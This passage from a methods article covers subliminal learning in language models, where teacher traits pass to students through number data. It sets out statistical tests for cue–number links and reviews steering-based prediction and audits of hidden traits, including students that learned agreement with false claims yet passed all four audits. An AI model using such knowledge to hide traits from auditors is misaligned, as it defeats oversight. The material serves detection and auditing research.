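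Two nouns count as similar in behaviour if the model gives similar responses to both. They count as similar internally if their hidden states have a high cosine. Schiekiera and colleagues correlated these two kinds of similarity over 500,000 pairs of nouns. They also measured how well a model's internal similarities match those of the other seven models:

| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation with the model's hidden-state similarities |
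|---|---|
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| Hidden states of the other models | 0.74 |

Forced choice accounts for about 18% of the variation in hidden-state similarity, and free association for about 3%. In free association the model can answer with any word, so two nouns rarely get the same responses even when the model represents them similarly. Forced choice avoids this by giving the model a set of candidates. Multiple-choice questions similarly helped models identify a trigger they couldn't produce in open answers.

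The last row matters more for hidden associations. The other models' hidden states predict a model's hidden states better than its own answers do, so most of what can be recovered is common to many models. To measure what the answers add, Schiekiera and colleagues predicted hidden-state similarities for held-out nouns. Other models and two older language-processing systems explained 56.9% of the variation, and adding the model's own answers raised this only to 58.7%.

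If only one model links owl with 087, the link would have to appear in that small addition or in what remains unexplained, so answers to ordinary association questions would probably miss it. The comparison is rough because the study used only frequent English nouns and no probabilities. Its results are also correlations, so they don't show that the model uses these similarities when it answers.

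### Predicting what a student will learn

Finding an association in a finished model differs from predicting whether a student will acquire the teacher's trait. Researchers have tried several measures for this, some based on outputs and some on hidden states.

Zur and colleagues used number frequencies in the training data to infer which animal the teacher loved. This can work because the numbers linked to an animal usually appear most often in that animal's own dataset. The method failed for some animals, such as the elephant, and subliminal learning was often weak for those animals too.

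This method mainly identifies the teacher rather than predicting transfer, and it has to choose from a known list of animals. Hu and colleagues recovered the animal from data that barely changed their Llama students, which shows that a dataset can carry a recognisable preference that a student doesn't learn.

Removing the suspected carrier is a better test of whether it matters. Zur and colleagues did this with a 5% filter, which cut owl transfer from 60% to about 28%. But this result covers one animal in one model, and the filter removes every rare token, including those with no link to owls.

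Blank and colleagues cite stronger evidence that transfer doesn't require linked numbers: Schrodi and colleagues found that it persists without entangled tokens. Divergence tokens seem to matter instead. If these are often tokens the teacher was likely to choose, they would pass a 5% filter, which could explain some of the remaining 28%. The frequencies of linked numbers could then reveal the teacher's preference without transmitting it.

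Blank and colleagues tried to predict transfer from the original model's hidden states. For each of 16 animals, they extracted the teacher vector, added it to the original model, and recorded how often the model then named that animal as its favourite. They separately trained a student on each teacher's numbers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the steered model's rate and the student's rate had a rank correlation of 0.752. With only 16 animals, the 95% interval is wide, about 0.4 to 0.9 by a standard approximation. Steering also predicted transfer in a Llama and an OLMo model.

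In Qwen, steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of the four preferences transferred to the student. Steering worked well for peacocks, but the student showed no preference for them after two passes through the data. After ten passes, it named peacocks about as often as the steered model did. So the steering rate may predict how strong a preference a student can eventually acquire better than it predicts the student's preference after a fixed amount of training.

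A student can also learn the vector without showing any trait. Blank and colleagues trained students on data from teachers steered with other vectors, including random ones. The students learned every vector, but their behaviour changed only when the vector had a clear meaning for the model. A test of the student's favourite animal would miss the vectors that left behaviour unchanged.

The steering rate involves no numbers, so it describes the cue and not the pair. It can help predict that a love of owls will transfer, but it can't show that 087 contributes to the transfer. Some animals may be easier to promote by any method, which would also produce a correlation.

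To see whether numbers from one model suit another, Blank and colleagues measured whether each model's steering vector made the numbers easier to predict. They used the relative fall in loss, where *L* is the average negative log probability per token:

$$\frac{L_{\text{unsteered}} - L_{\text{steered}}}{L_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

Steering a model with its own vector usually helped it predict numbers it had written under the same trait. Steering OLMo with its own vector made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers, which fits the finding that subliminal learning rarely works between different models. The vectors did help across two OLMo models from the same family, so the models don't always need identical weights.

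There is less reason to expect Velmurugan's patching results to predict transfer than there is for steering. The donor coefficient doesn't measure how strongly numbers affect an animal, so it can be the same for an animal they hardly affect and one they affect strongly.

### Matching the audit to the carrier

Madl argues that no single audit can work for all subliminal learning, because different signals reach the student through different parts of the model. The part a signal depends on is its carrier. Madl identifies a carrier by removing or replacing it and checking that the transfer disappears while the rest of the model's behaviour remains.

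The clearest success comes from a small image classifier. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits, but it also has extra outputs that this training never uses. A student network with the same random starting weights learns only to copy those extra outputs on images of pure noise, yet it then recognises digits well above chance.

Madl predicts this transfer before the student trains, with a measure called coverage. Let *d*₀ be the direction of the student's first weight update and *u* the direction in which the teacher's weights moved as it learned digits:

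$$\text{coverage} = \cos(d_0, u)$$

For example, if *u* is (1, 0) and the first update is (0.4, 0.3), coverage is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Doubling the update leaves coverage unchanged, because only the update's direction affects it, not its length. Coverage had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with how well students recognised digits. Changing the coverage also changed the transfer, so coverage measures something the transfer depends on.

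The same measure, coverage, fails in language models when the trait is a preference for one token. The signal then depends on overlaps between output vectors, which are similar in separately trained models, so the starting weights matter little. In one family of models, coverage still correlated with transfer, but intervening on coverage had no effect. In a Qwen model that uses the same matrix for input and output vectors, coverage did no better than chance.

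Madl therefore distinguishes three standards for such a measure. A measure is predictive if it correlates with transfer, mechanistic if changing what it measures changes the transfer, and deployable if a fixed threshold gives a known rate of missed cases for new traits and models. Blank and colleagues' steering rate is predictive for animals. There is some evidence that it is also mechanistic, since removing the teacher vector while the teacher generated its numbers prevented nearly all transfer. But a correlation over 16 animals doesn't provide a threshold an auditor could use on an unknown trait.

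| Trait in Madl's tests | Carrier | Prediction from the first update | Scan of the finished student for unusually likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits | Inner layers of a small network | Works | Not applicable |
| Preference for one token | Overlapping output vectors | Unreliable | Works |
| Agreeing with false claims | Inner layers of a language model | Only a weak sign | Finds nothing to flag |

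For the middle row, Madl's tool compares the student with its original model and flags tokens that have become unusually likely. It then edits the output vector of each flagged token to test whether overlap is the cause. Madl uses students trained on clean data to set the false-positive rate.

The same scan might reveal a student model's preference for owls, however the model acquired it, because the preference makes the word "owl" more likely. The student must still be tested in a context where the preference appears.

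Agreement with false claims has no such token. The students that picked up this habit from their teacher passed all four of Madl's audits in two model families. A clean token scan would have been falsely reassuring, since the behaviour depends on what the user claims, not on a general preference for a word. Madl knows of no reliable audit for this kind of transfer and recommends controlling where the teacher comes from and how the student is trained.

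## Designing a test that separates a real link from an artefact

A researcher who tries enough animals, wordings, layers and scoring formulas will almost always find a pair that looks linked. The protocol below reduces this risk by requiring the researcher to fix as many choices as possible before seeing any scores, and to state for each step what result would lead them to abandon the claim.

| Step | What the researcher does | Result that ends the claim |
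|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Choose one of the four meanings of "link" and the smallest effect that would matter | No possible result would count against the claim |
| 2. Fix the materials | List the cues, the exact tokens and the prompts | The model doesn't use the listed tokens, for instance because it splits 087 into digits |
| 3. Split the wordings | Use one half to choose pairs and the other half to test them | The pair's advantage disappears in the test half |
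| 4. Score both directions | Run forward and reverse queries against their base rates | Neither direction shows a rise |
| 5. Remove general effects | Double-centre both tables of scores | The residual is too small to matter |
| 6. Shuffle the pairings | Match cues with the wrong numbers and score again | Wrong pairings often score as high as the real one |
| 7. Read the hidden state | Apply a readout that has never seen the pairing | The readout finds "owl" equally well after any number |
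| 8. Intervene | Swap in the state from the 087 run | A state from an unrelated number has the same effect |
| 9. Repeat | Use new phrasings and a second model | The effect depends on one phrase |

A null result refutes a claim only if the test could have detected the link. Even then, it may refute only part of the claim. If 087 makes "owl" more likely but a love of owls doesn't make 087 more likely, the link isn't two-way, but it may still be one-way. Similarly, a failed readout refutes the claim that the readout can find "owl" in that state, but the outputs may still vary together.

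### Settling the claim and the materials

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sorts the errors of interpretability research into four kinds. One is measuring something other than what is claimed, such as decoding a concept from a network and reporting that the network computes it. A simple way to guard against this is to write down the claim, the measurement and the result that would count against the claim side by side. Velmurugan includes such a table. For example, the claim that a copied state gains control earlier in the larger Llama model would have weakened if the difference had vanished when both models had eight layers left.

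For owl and 087, a complete claim might be that telling Llama 3.1 8B to love owls raises the log probability of the single token 087 by at least 0.3 more than the general effects predict. A rise of 0.3 makes a token about 35% more likely. Without a minimum like this, a researcher can always explain a null result by saying the link was too small for the test to detect.

The materials include the list of numbers, the question, the neutral prompt and every spelling that will count as a mention of each animal. The researcher then writes, say, 32 wordings of the instruction and randomly assigns 16 to each half. Near-copies should stay in the same half, because "You love owls" and "You really love owls" could favour the same number by luck. Only the wordings are split, so both halves cover all the numbers.

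### A worked example with invented data

All the figures in this example are invented. Each score is how much a number's log probability rises above its base rate when the prompt tells the model to love the animal, averaged over 16 wordings. The score from the selection half comes before the slash, and the score from the test half comes after it.

| | 087 | 312 | 540 | 926 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
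| Owl | 1.4 / 1.3 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 0.4 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Cat | 0.6 / 0.5 | 1.6 / 1.7 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Wolf | 0.4 / 0.5 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 |
| Peacock | 2.0 / 2.1 | 3.8 / 2.9 | 2.2 / 2.2 | 2.4 / 2.4 | 2.6 / 2.4 |
| Mean | 1.1 / 1.1 | 2.0 / 1.8 | 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.2 / 1.2 | 1.325 / 1.275 |

Peacock and 312 look more strongly linked than owl and 087. In the selection half, the peacock instruction makes 312 about 45 times more likely, while the owl instruction makes 087 only about 4 times more likely. The peacock pair also has the highest score in the test half, so a researcher who checked only whether the raw score stays high on new wordings would report a link.

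But the peacock instruction raises every number, and every animal raises 312. Double centring removes both effects. In the selection half it gives:

$$\text{owl–087: } 1.4 - 0.9 - 1.1 + 1.325 = 0.725$$

$$\text{peacock–312: } 3.8 - 2.6 - 2.0 + 1.325 = 0.525$$

The owl pair now has the larger residual, but the peacock pair still looks like a real link. Suppose differences between wordings give each averaged score a standard deviation of 0.2. Centring a table of this size reduces that to 0.15, so the peacock residual is 3.5 standard deviations above zero.

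In the test half, the residuals are 0.575 for owl–087 and −0.025 for peacock–312. Peacock and 312 were never linked. By chance, the wordings used to select the pair favoured 312 by 0.8, or four standard deviations. A deviation that large would be very unlikely in a table of 16 scores, but it is about the largest we would expect among 19,980 unlinked pairs.

Neither correction would have been enough alone. General effects recur with every wording, so new wordings don't remove them, and centring doesn't remove luck.

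Suppose the reverse queries, centred in the same way, give 0.50 for owl–087 and 0.05 for peacock–312 in the test half. The owl pair then passes in both directions.

### How many numbers the test needs

When a study correlates forward and reverse scores over all the numbers, its precision depends on how many numbers there are. If the numbers are independent and the true correlation is small, the standard error is about

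$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

This gives a standard error of 0.03 for the 1,110 numbers in Velmurugan's queries and 0.06 for the 256 in the patching experiment. To have an 80% chance of passing a two-sided test at the 5% level, a correlation has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is 0.084 with 1,110 numbers and 0.175 with 256. A correlation of 0.109, Velmurugan's average for the smaller Llama model, would therefore be detectable for a single animal with 1,110 numbers but usually not with 256. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 would take about 3,100 numbers, and Llama doesn't have that many single-token numbers of up to three digits.

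Dependence between numbers makes both standard errors larger. Suppose numbers with the same first digit tend to have similar scores. The 1,110 numbers form ten such groups of *g* = 111. If ρ<sub>x</sub> and ρ<sub>y</sub> are the correlations within a group for the forward and reverse scores, a standard approximation is

$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + (g-1)\,\rho_x\,\rho_y}{n-1}}$$

If both correlations are 0.2, the standard error rises from 0.03 to 0.07, because the 1,110 numbers carry only as much information as about 200 independent ones. A correlation of 0.109 for one animal is then no longer convincing. For 256 three-digit numbers in groups of about 26, the standard error rises from 0.06 to 0.09.

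Averaging over 18 animals would reduce a standard error of 0.03 to 0.007 if the animals were independent. They share the same numbers and some of the same general effects, so the actual reduction is smaller. To calculate intervals for the patching results, Velmurugan resamples both the animals and the pairs of numbers, which allows for variation in both, but for the correlations he resamples only the animals.

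For a single pair, the evidence comes from the wordings instead. If the centred score varies between wordings with standard deviation *s*, detecting a residual of size *L* takes about

$$K = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{L}\right)^2$$

wordings in the test half. In the invented data *s* is 0.6, so 16 wordings are plenty for a residual near 0.6, but the stated minimum of 0.3 would need about 32. If the owl residual had come out at 0.1, the researcher could not have concluded that the link was smaller than 0.3.

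### How many shuffles the test needs

Shuffling the animals gives a p-value without assuming that the numbers are independent. The researcher correlates each animal's full set of forward scores with another animal's reverse scores. Keeping each set whole preserves any dependence between numbers such as 087 and 088. Shuffling individual numbers would destroy that dependence and make chance correlations look smaller than they are.

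Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the exact p-value for *m* distinct random shuffles, of which *b* score at least as high as the real pairing:

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The ones in the p-value formula count the real pairing as one of the possible arrangements. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows that adding the original arrangement to the random ones can make the test exact. If the same shuffle can come up twice, the formula slightly overstates the p-value, which makes a false positive less likely.

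Velmurugan's wrong-animal control shifts the 18 animal labels around a circle by 1 to 17 places. Together with the original order, that makes 18 arrangements, so the p-value can't fall below 1/18, or about 0.056. In both Llama models the correct animals score far above every shift, but the p-value would still be 0.056. Velmurugan reports the shifts as a range, which is reasonable. A lower p-value requires random permutations of the labels, of which there are about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. With 999 of them, the p-value can fall to 0.001.

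Leaving out the ones in the formula does little harm in a single test but a lot in a search. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and those p-values would stay at zero after any correction for multiple testing. With 19,980 animal-number pairs and 999 shuffles each, about 20 pairs would get a p-value of zero by chance. Even with the right formula, a Bonferroni correction (dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests) would require about 400,000 shuffles per pair, while testing one pair chosen in the selection half requires only 19.

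However, shuffling animal labels works badly when only one pair has a link. The selected pairs in the invented data are owl–087, peacock–312, cat–540 and wolf–926 (540 and 926 tie for both the cat and the wolf). Their test residuals average 0.175. Of the 24 ways to match four animals with four numbers, six keep owl with 087, and five of those six average at least 0.175. The p-value is therefore 5/24, or 0.21, even though the owl link is real. With 18 animals, one shuffle in 18 leaves the owl's label in place, so a single link typically gives a p-value of around 0.03, no matter how strong the link is.

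To test a claim about one pair, the researcher can instead rank 087 among all 1,110 numbers by their test-half residuals for owls. If 087 comes first, the p-value is 1/1,110, or about 0.0009. This assumes that without a link, every number would be equally likely to come first. Numbers whose scores vary more between wordings break that assumption, so it's better to divide each residual by its standard error and to compare 087 with numbers of similar length and base rate.

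### Reading the state and changing it

A probe trained to recognise owls from prompts without numbers cannot learn the pairing. Suppose 087 gets a centred owl score of 0.9, while the scores for other numbers vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the peacock score after 312 is not unusual. Only the owl pair passes this step. The researcher should use the selection half to choose the layer and position, because trying 32 layers and several positions is another search.

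In the last test, the researcher copies hidden states between runs with different numbers. Suppose the centred owl score is 0.5 in the 087 run and −0.1 in the 540 run. Copying the state from the 087 run into the 540 run raises the owl score by 0.5, to 0.4, while copying states from ten other numbers raises it by 0.02 on average. The 087 state transfers five sixths of the difference between the two runs, and the effect is specific to 087.

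Suppose the score for peacocks is 0.05 in the 312 run and 0 in the 540 run, and the swap raises it from 0 to 0.05. The swap has transferred the whole difference, but that difference is negligible. Results from a swap should therefore include both the share of the difference that transferred and the size of the difference. The claim of control fails if either is close to zero, or if swapping in unrelated numbers has the same effect.

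Even a successful swap doesn't identify a unique mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that incompatible explanations can all score highly on this kind of test. One reason is that networks often have several routes that are each sufficient to produce an answer. More varied interventions can help separate the explanations, and when they can't, the paper recommends reporting all that remain.

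### New phrasings and a second model

The test half uses new wordings, but all of them may still tell the model to love something. Repeating the test on paraphrases therefore requires larger changes in phrasing, such as "Owls are your favourite subject". The reverse query could use Chauhan and Shah's neutral sentence, "the number is *n*". If 087 makes "owl" more likely only after the word "love", the claim must be limited to a link within that phrase.

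Paraphrases can also leave too much unchanged. Nief and colleagues trained students with an empty system message, and preferences for owls and wolves still transferred. The training and test prompts then shared only the chat template, the fixed tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Switching on the learned correction only at those tokens recreated the effect, and switching it on everywhere except those tokens removed it. Rewording every sentence in both prompts could therefore leave the tokens that the effect depends on in place. So it's worth testing a trained student on new questions and new surrounding text separately.

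Hu and colleagues used meaningless tokens to strengthen transfer, and they kept the same tokens in the system message during testing. If a model trained this way fails on a paraphrase, the failure might mean only that the paraphrase removed those tokens.

The second model should be tested on the same pair, because searching again for its own best number would be a new experiment. If the owl–087 link appears in one model but not in another, the result refutes a claim about language models in general, but not a claim about the first model. The comparison is easier with a closely related model that uses the same tokeniser, because if the second model splits 087 into digits, the measurement changes too.

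### Controls with a known answer

A positive control contains a link that the researcher put there, so a test that doesn't detect it has failed. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, provide one for signals in training data. They train a steering vector that makes a model produce a chosen answer, such as "owl", or a phrase, such as "AI is superior to humans". They then add the vector to the hidden states in most of the teacher model's layers while it writes lists of numbers, and discard any reply that isn't purely numeric.

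To test recovery, the researchers freeze a fresh copy of the model and train a single vector to make the teacher's numbers more likely, without access to the original vector. They then measure the cosine similarity between the two vectors. They also add the recovered vector at different strengths while the model answers 20 neutral questions, and ask GPT-4o to describe what the vector represents. A separate judge scores the description from 0 to 3.

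Across four models, nine animals and eight phrases, the recovered vectors had high cosines with the originals, and the descriptions were accurate. The same procedure gave values near zero on numbers from an unsteered model. An earlier version of the paper, *Stronger Encoding of Hidden Signals* (2026), reports cosines consistently above 0.5, whereas the cosine between two unrelated directions in a few thousand dimensions would rarely exceed 0.05. Recovery was better for preferences that had transferred more strongly to students. The strength of transfer had a correlation of 0.46 with the cosine and 0.63 with the judge's score.

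Because the researchers planted the signal themselves, they can also change it and check whether the result changes too. When Morgulis and Hewitt subtracted the vector from the teacher instead of adding it, the students' hidden states generally shifted the opposite way. When they steered later layers in the teacher, the largest shift in the student also moved to later layers. An artefact of training on numbers would be unlikely to follow both changes.

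This control has a narrow scope. The recovery method assumes that a single direction was added across a continuous band of layers. In preliminary experiments, it did not work when the teacher had a written instruction, which is the usual setup for owls and numbers. Hu and colleagues' search for a system message has the opposite weakness, so success on one kind of planted signal doesn't guarantee success on another.

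Planted signals may also be easier to find than natural ones. Morgulis and Hewitt used a steered teacher and found that preferences transferred even when they trained all the student's weights. Nief and colleagues had also trained all the weights, but with a teacher given a written instruction, and found no transfer. However, a preference could transfer strongly with one random seed and hardly at all with another, so testing a single planted model isn't enough.

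How a link is planted also affects how hard it is to find. Sheshadri and colleagues found that hidden behaviours were easier to audit when models had learned them from synthetic documents than from demonstrations, and harder to audit when the models had been trained more thoroughly not to confess. A positive control should therefore resemble the suspected link in strength and in how the model learned it.

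None of these studies plants a link between one animal and one number. A researcher could do that without training by adding a tenth of the owl's output vector to another number's output vector. If the two vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, an instruction that raises the logit of "owl" by 10 by pushing the final state along the owl vector will raise that number's logit by 1. The method requires a model with separate input and output matrices. It can check the output steps and the vector comparison, but not the readout or the swaps, because it leaves the hidden states unchanged. A good decoy is a model trained so that *every* animal instruction makes 312 more likely. If a test finds a link between peacocks and 312 in that model, it hasn't removed the general effects.

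A negative control should be a model that lacks the link but is otherwise as similar as possible. When the claim is about a trained student, the best choice is a student trained in the same way on numbers from a neutral teacher. Blank and colleagues' neutral student had a cosine of about 0.1 with the teacher vectors, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance, so training on any numbers seems to produce some alignment. Comparing the real student's cosine with zero would wrongly attribute that alignment to the trait.

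A model that learned its links in ordinary pretraining has no otherwise identical version without them to compare it with. One substitute is the same architecture with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for testing so many regions. The paper reproduces the problem with an untrained BERT language model and 300 film reviews. Some of the model's internal components correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. In a fuller test, comparison with random networks removed some false discoveries from probing and made other effects much smaller.

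Random weights remove everything the model has learned, so outperforming them is an easy test to pass. The paper also suggests reinitialising one block of layers, using a partly trained version of the model, or randomly rotating the hidden states. A rotation keeps the distances between states but destroys their alignment with the output vectors, so it is a good control for the logit lens. It doesn't affect a linear probe retrained afterwards, because the probe can learn the rotated directions equally well.

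A few controls give only a rough estimate of a test's error rate. If a test finds no link in any of 20 neutral models, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 neutral models with no false positives.

### Reading the results together

The table below covers every combination of results. "Output" means a pair-specific effect in the test half. "Readout" means the probe finds "owl" after 087 more than after other numbers. "Control" means swapping in the 087 state raises "owl" more than swapping in states from other numbers does. "No" applies only to the layers and positions the researcher tried.

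| Output | Readout | Control | Best explanation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The state contains information about owls and influences the answer | Remove the owl direction from the 087 run, then edit the output vectors |
| Yes | Yes | No | The state holds a trace of owls that the model doesn't use there | Swap states at other positions, and across several layers together |
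| Yes | No | Yes | The state controls the answer in a form the readout can't decode, perhaps by encoding only the number | Apply the readout at later layers |
| Yes | No | No | The link is real, but the researcher looked in the wrong place | Try more layers and positions, with a planted link as a check |
| No | Yes | Yes | Another part of the model cancels the effect, or the output test missed it | Score more spellings and wordings |
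| No | Yes | No | The model represents the link but doesn't use it for this question, or the probe is wrong | Ask a different question, and test the probe on a neutral model |
| No | No | Yes | The intervention creates an effect that normal runs don't have | Swap the whole state instead of one direction, and try random directions of the same length |
| No | No | No | There is no link of the size the test could detect | Check that the test finds a planted link of that size, then stop |

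The fourth row can't hold throughout the model, because swapping the final state at the answer position must transfer any effect on the output. If it doesn't, the code probably has an error.

Even three positive results don't show that training on 087 makes a student model prefer owls. Velmurugan compared how strongly a copied internal state controlled the answer with published transfer results for 16 animals, and found a rank correlation of only 0.111. To test whether the numbers affect training, researchers need to train a student without them.

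### What output access can establish

A researcher who can only query the model can complete steps 1 to 6 and repeat them on paraphrases and other models. These tests are enough to establish whether owl and 087 vary together beyond their general effects, how large the effect is, whether it runs in both directions and how widely it holds. With enough wordings and a successful positive control, they can also show that any link in those prompts is smaller than a stated size. If the provider allows fine-tuning, the researcher can use it to plant the control link.

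The eight rows of the table then reduce to two, output effect or no output effect. A positive result can't show whether the output vectors overlap, where the link arises or which state controls it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that several explanations can fit the same inputs and outputs. Testing related prompts, such as the same number in Roman numerals, can still make some explanations less likely. After a negative result, the model may still represent the link without expressing it in these answers.

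If the researcher sees only the model's written answers, the reverse query is the practical test. Limited access may matter less for finding hidden behaviours more broadly, since Sheshadri and colleagues' auditing agent did best with tools that only query the model. Several tools that worked well on their own did not improve the agent's results when it had to decide how to use them.

### What to disclose

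The write-up should let a reader repeat the test and judge how much searching came before the result. At a minimum, it should include:

- **The claim.** Which meaning of "link" the researcher tested, the smallest effect that would matter, and whether the evidence describes the outputs, predicts something or shows control.
- **The materials.** The exact model version, system messages, questions and token spellings, including any animals or numbers the researcher dropped.
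- **The search.** How many pairs, wordings, layers, positions and formulas the researcher tried, and which choices came before the results.
- **The uncertainty.** The raw and centred effects with intervals, what the researcher resampled to get them, and the number and type of shuffles behind each p-value.
- **The controls.** How often the test found planted links of each size and how often it raised a false alarm, with the failures included.
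- **The changes.** Any repair to the method after seeing data. Velmurugan, for example, kept the failed patching formula in the analysis record.
- **The computation.** The hardware and numerical precision. Rerunning the smaller Llama model on different hardware changed Velmurugan's main vector-similarity correlation by less than 0.001, but Morgulis and Hewitt's vector recovery stalled or failed without a particular 16-bit setting.
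- **The remaining explanations.** Which alternatives the results rule out and which they don't.
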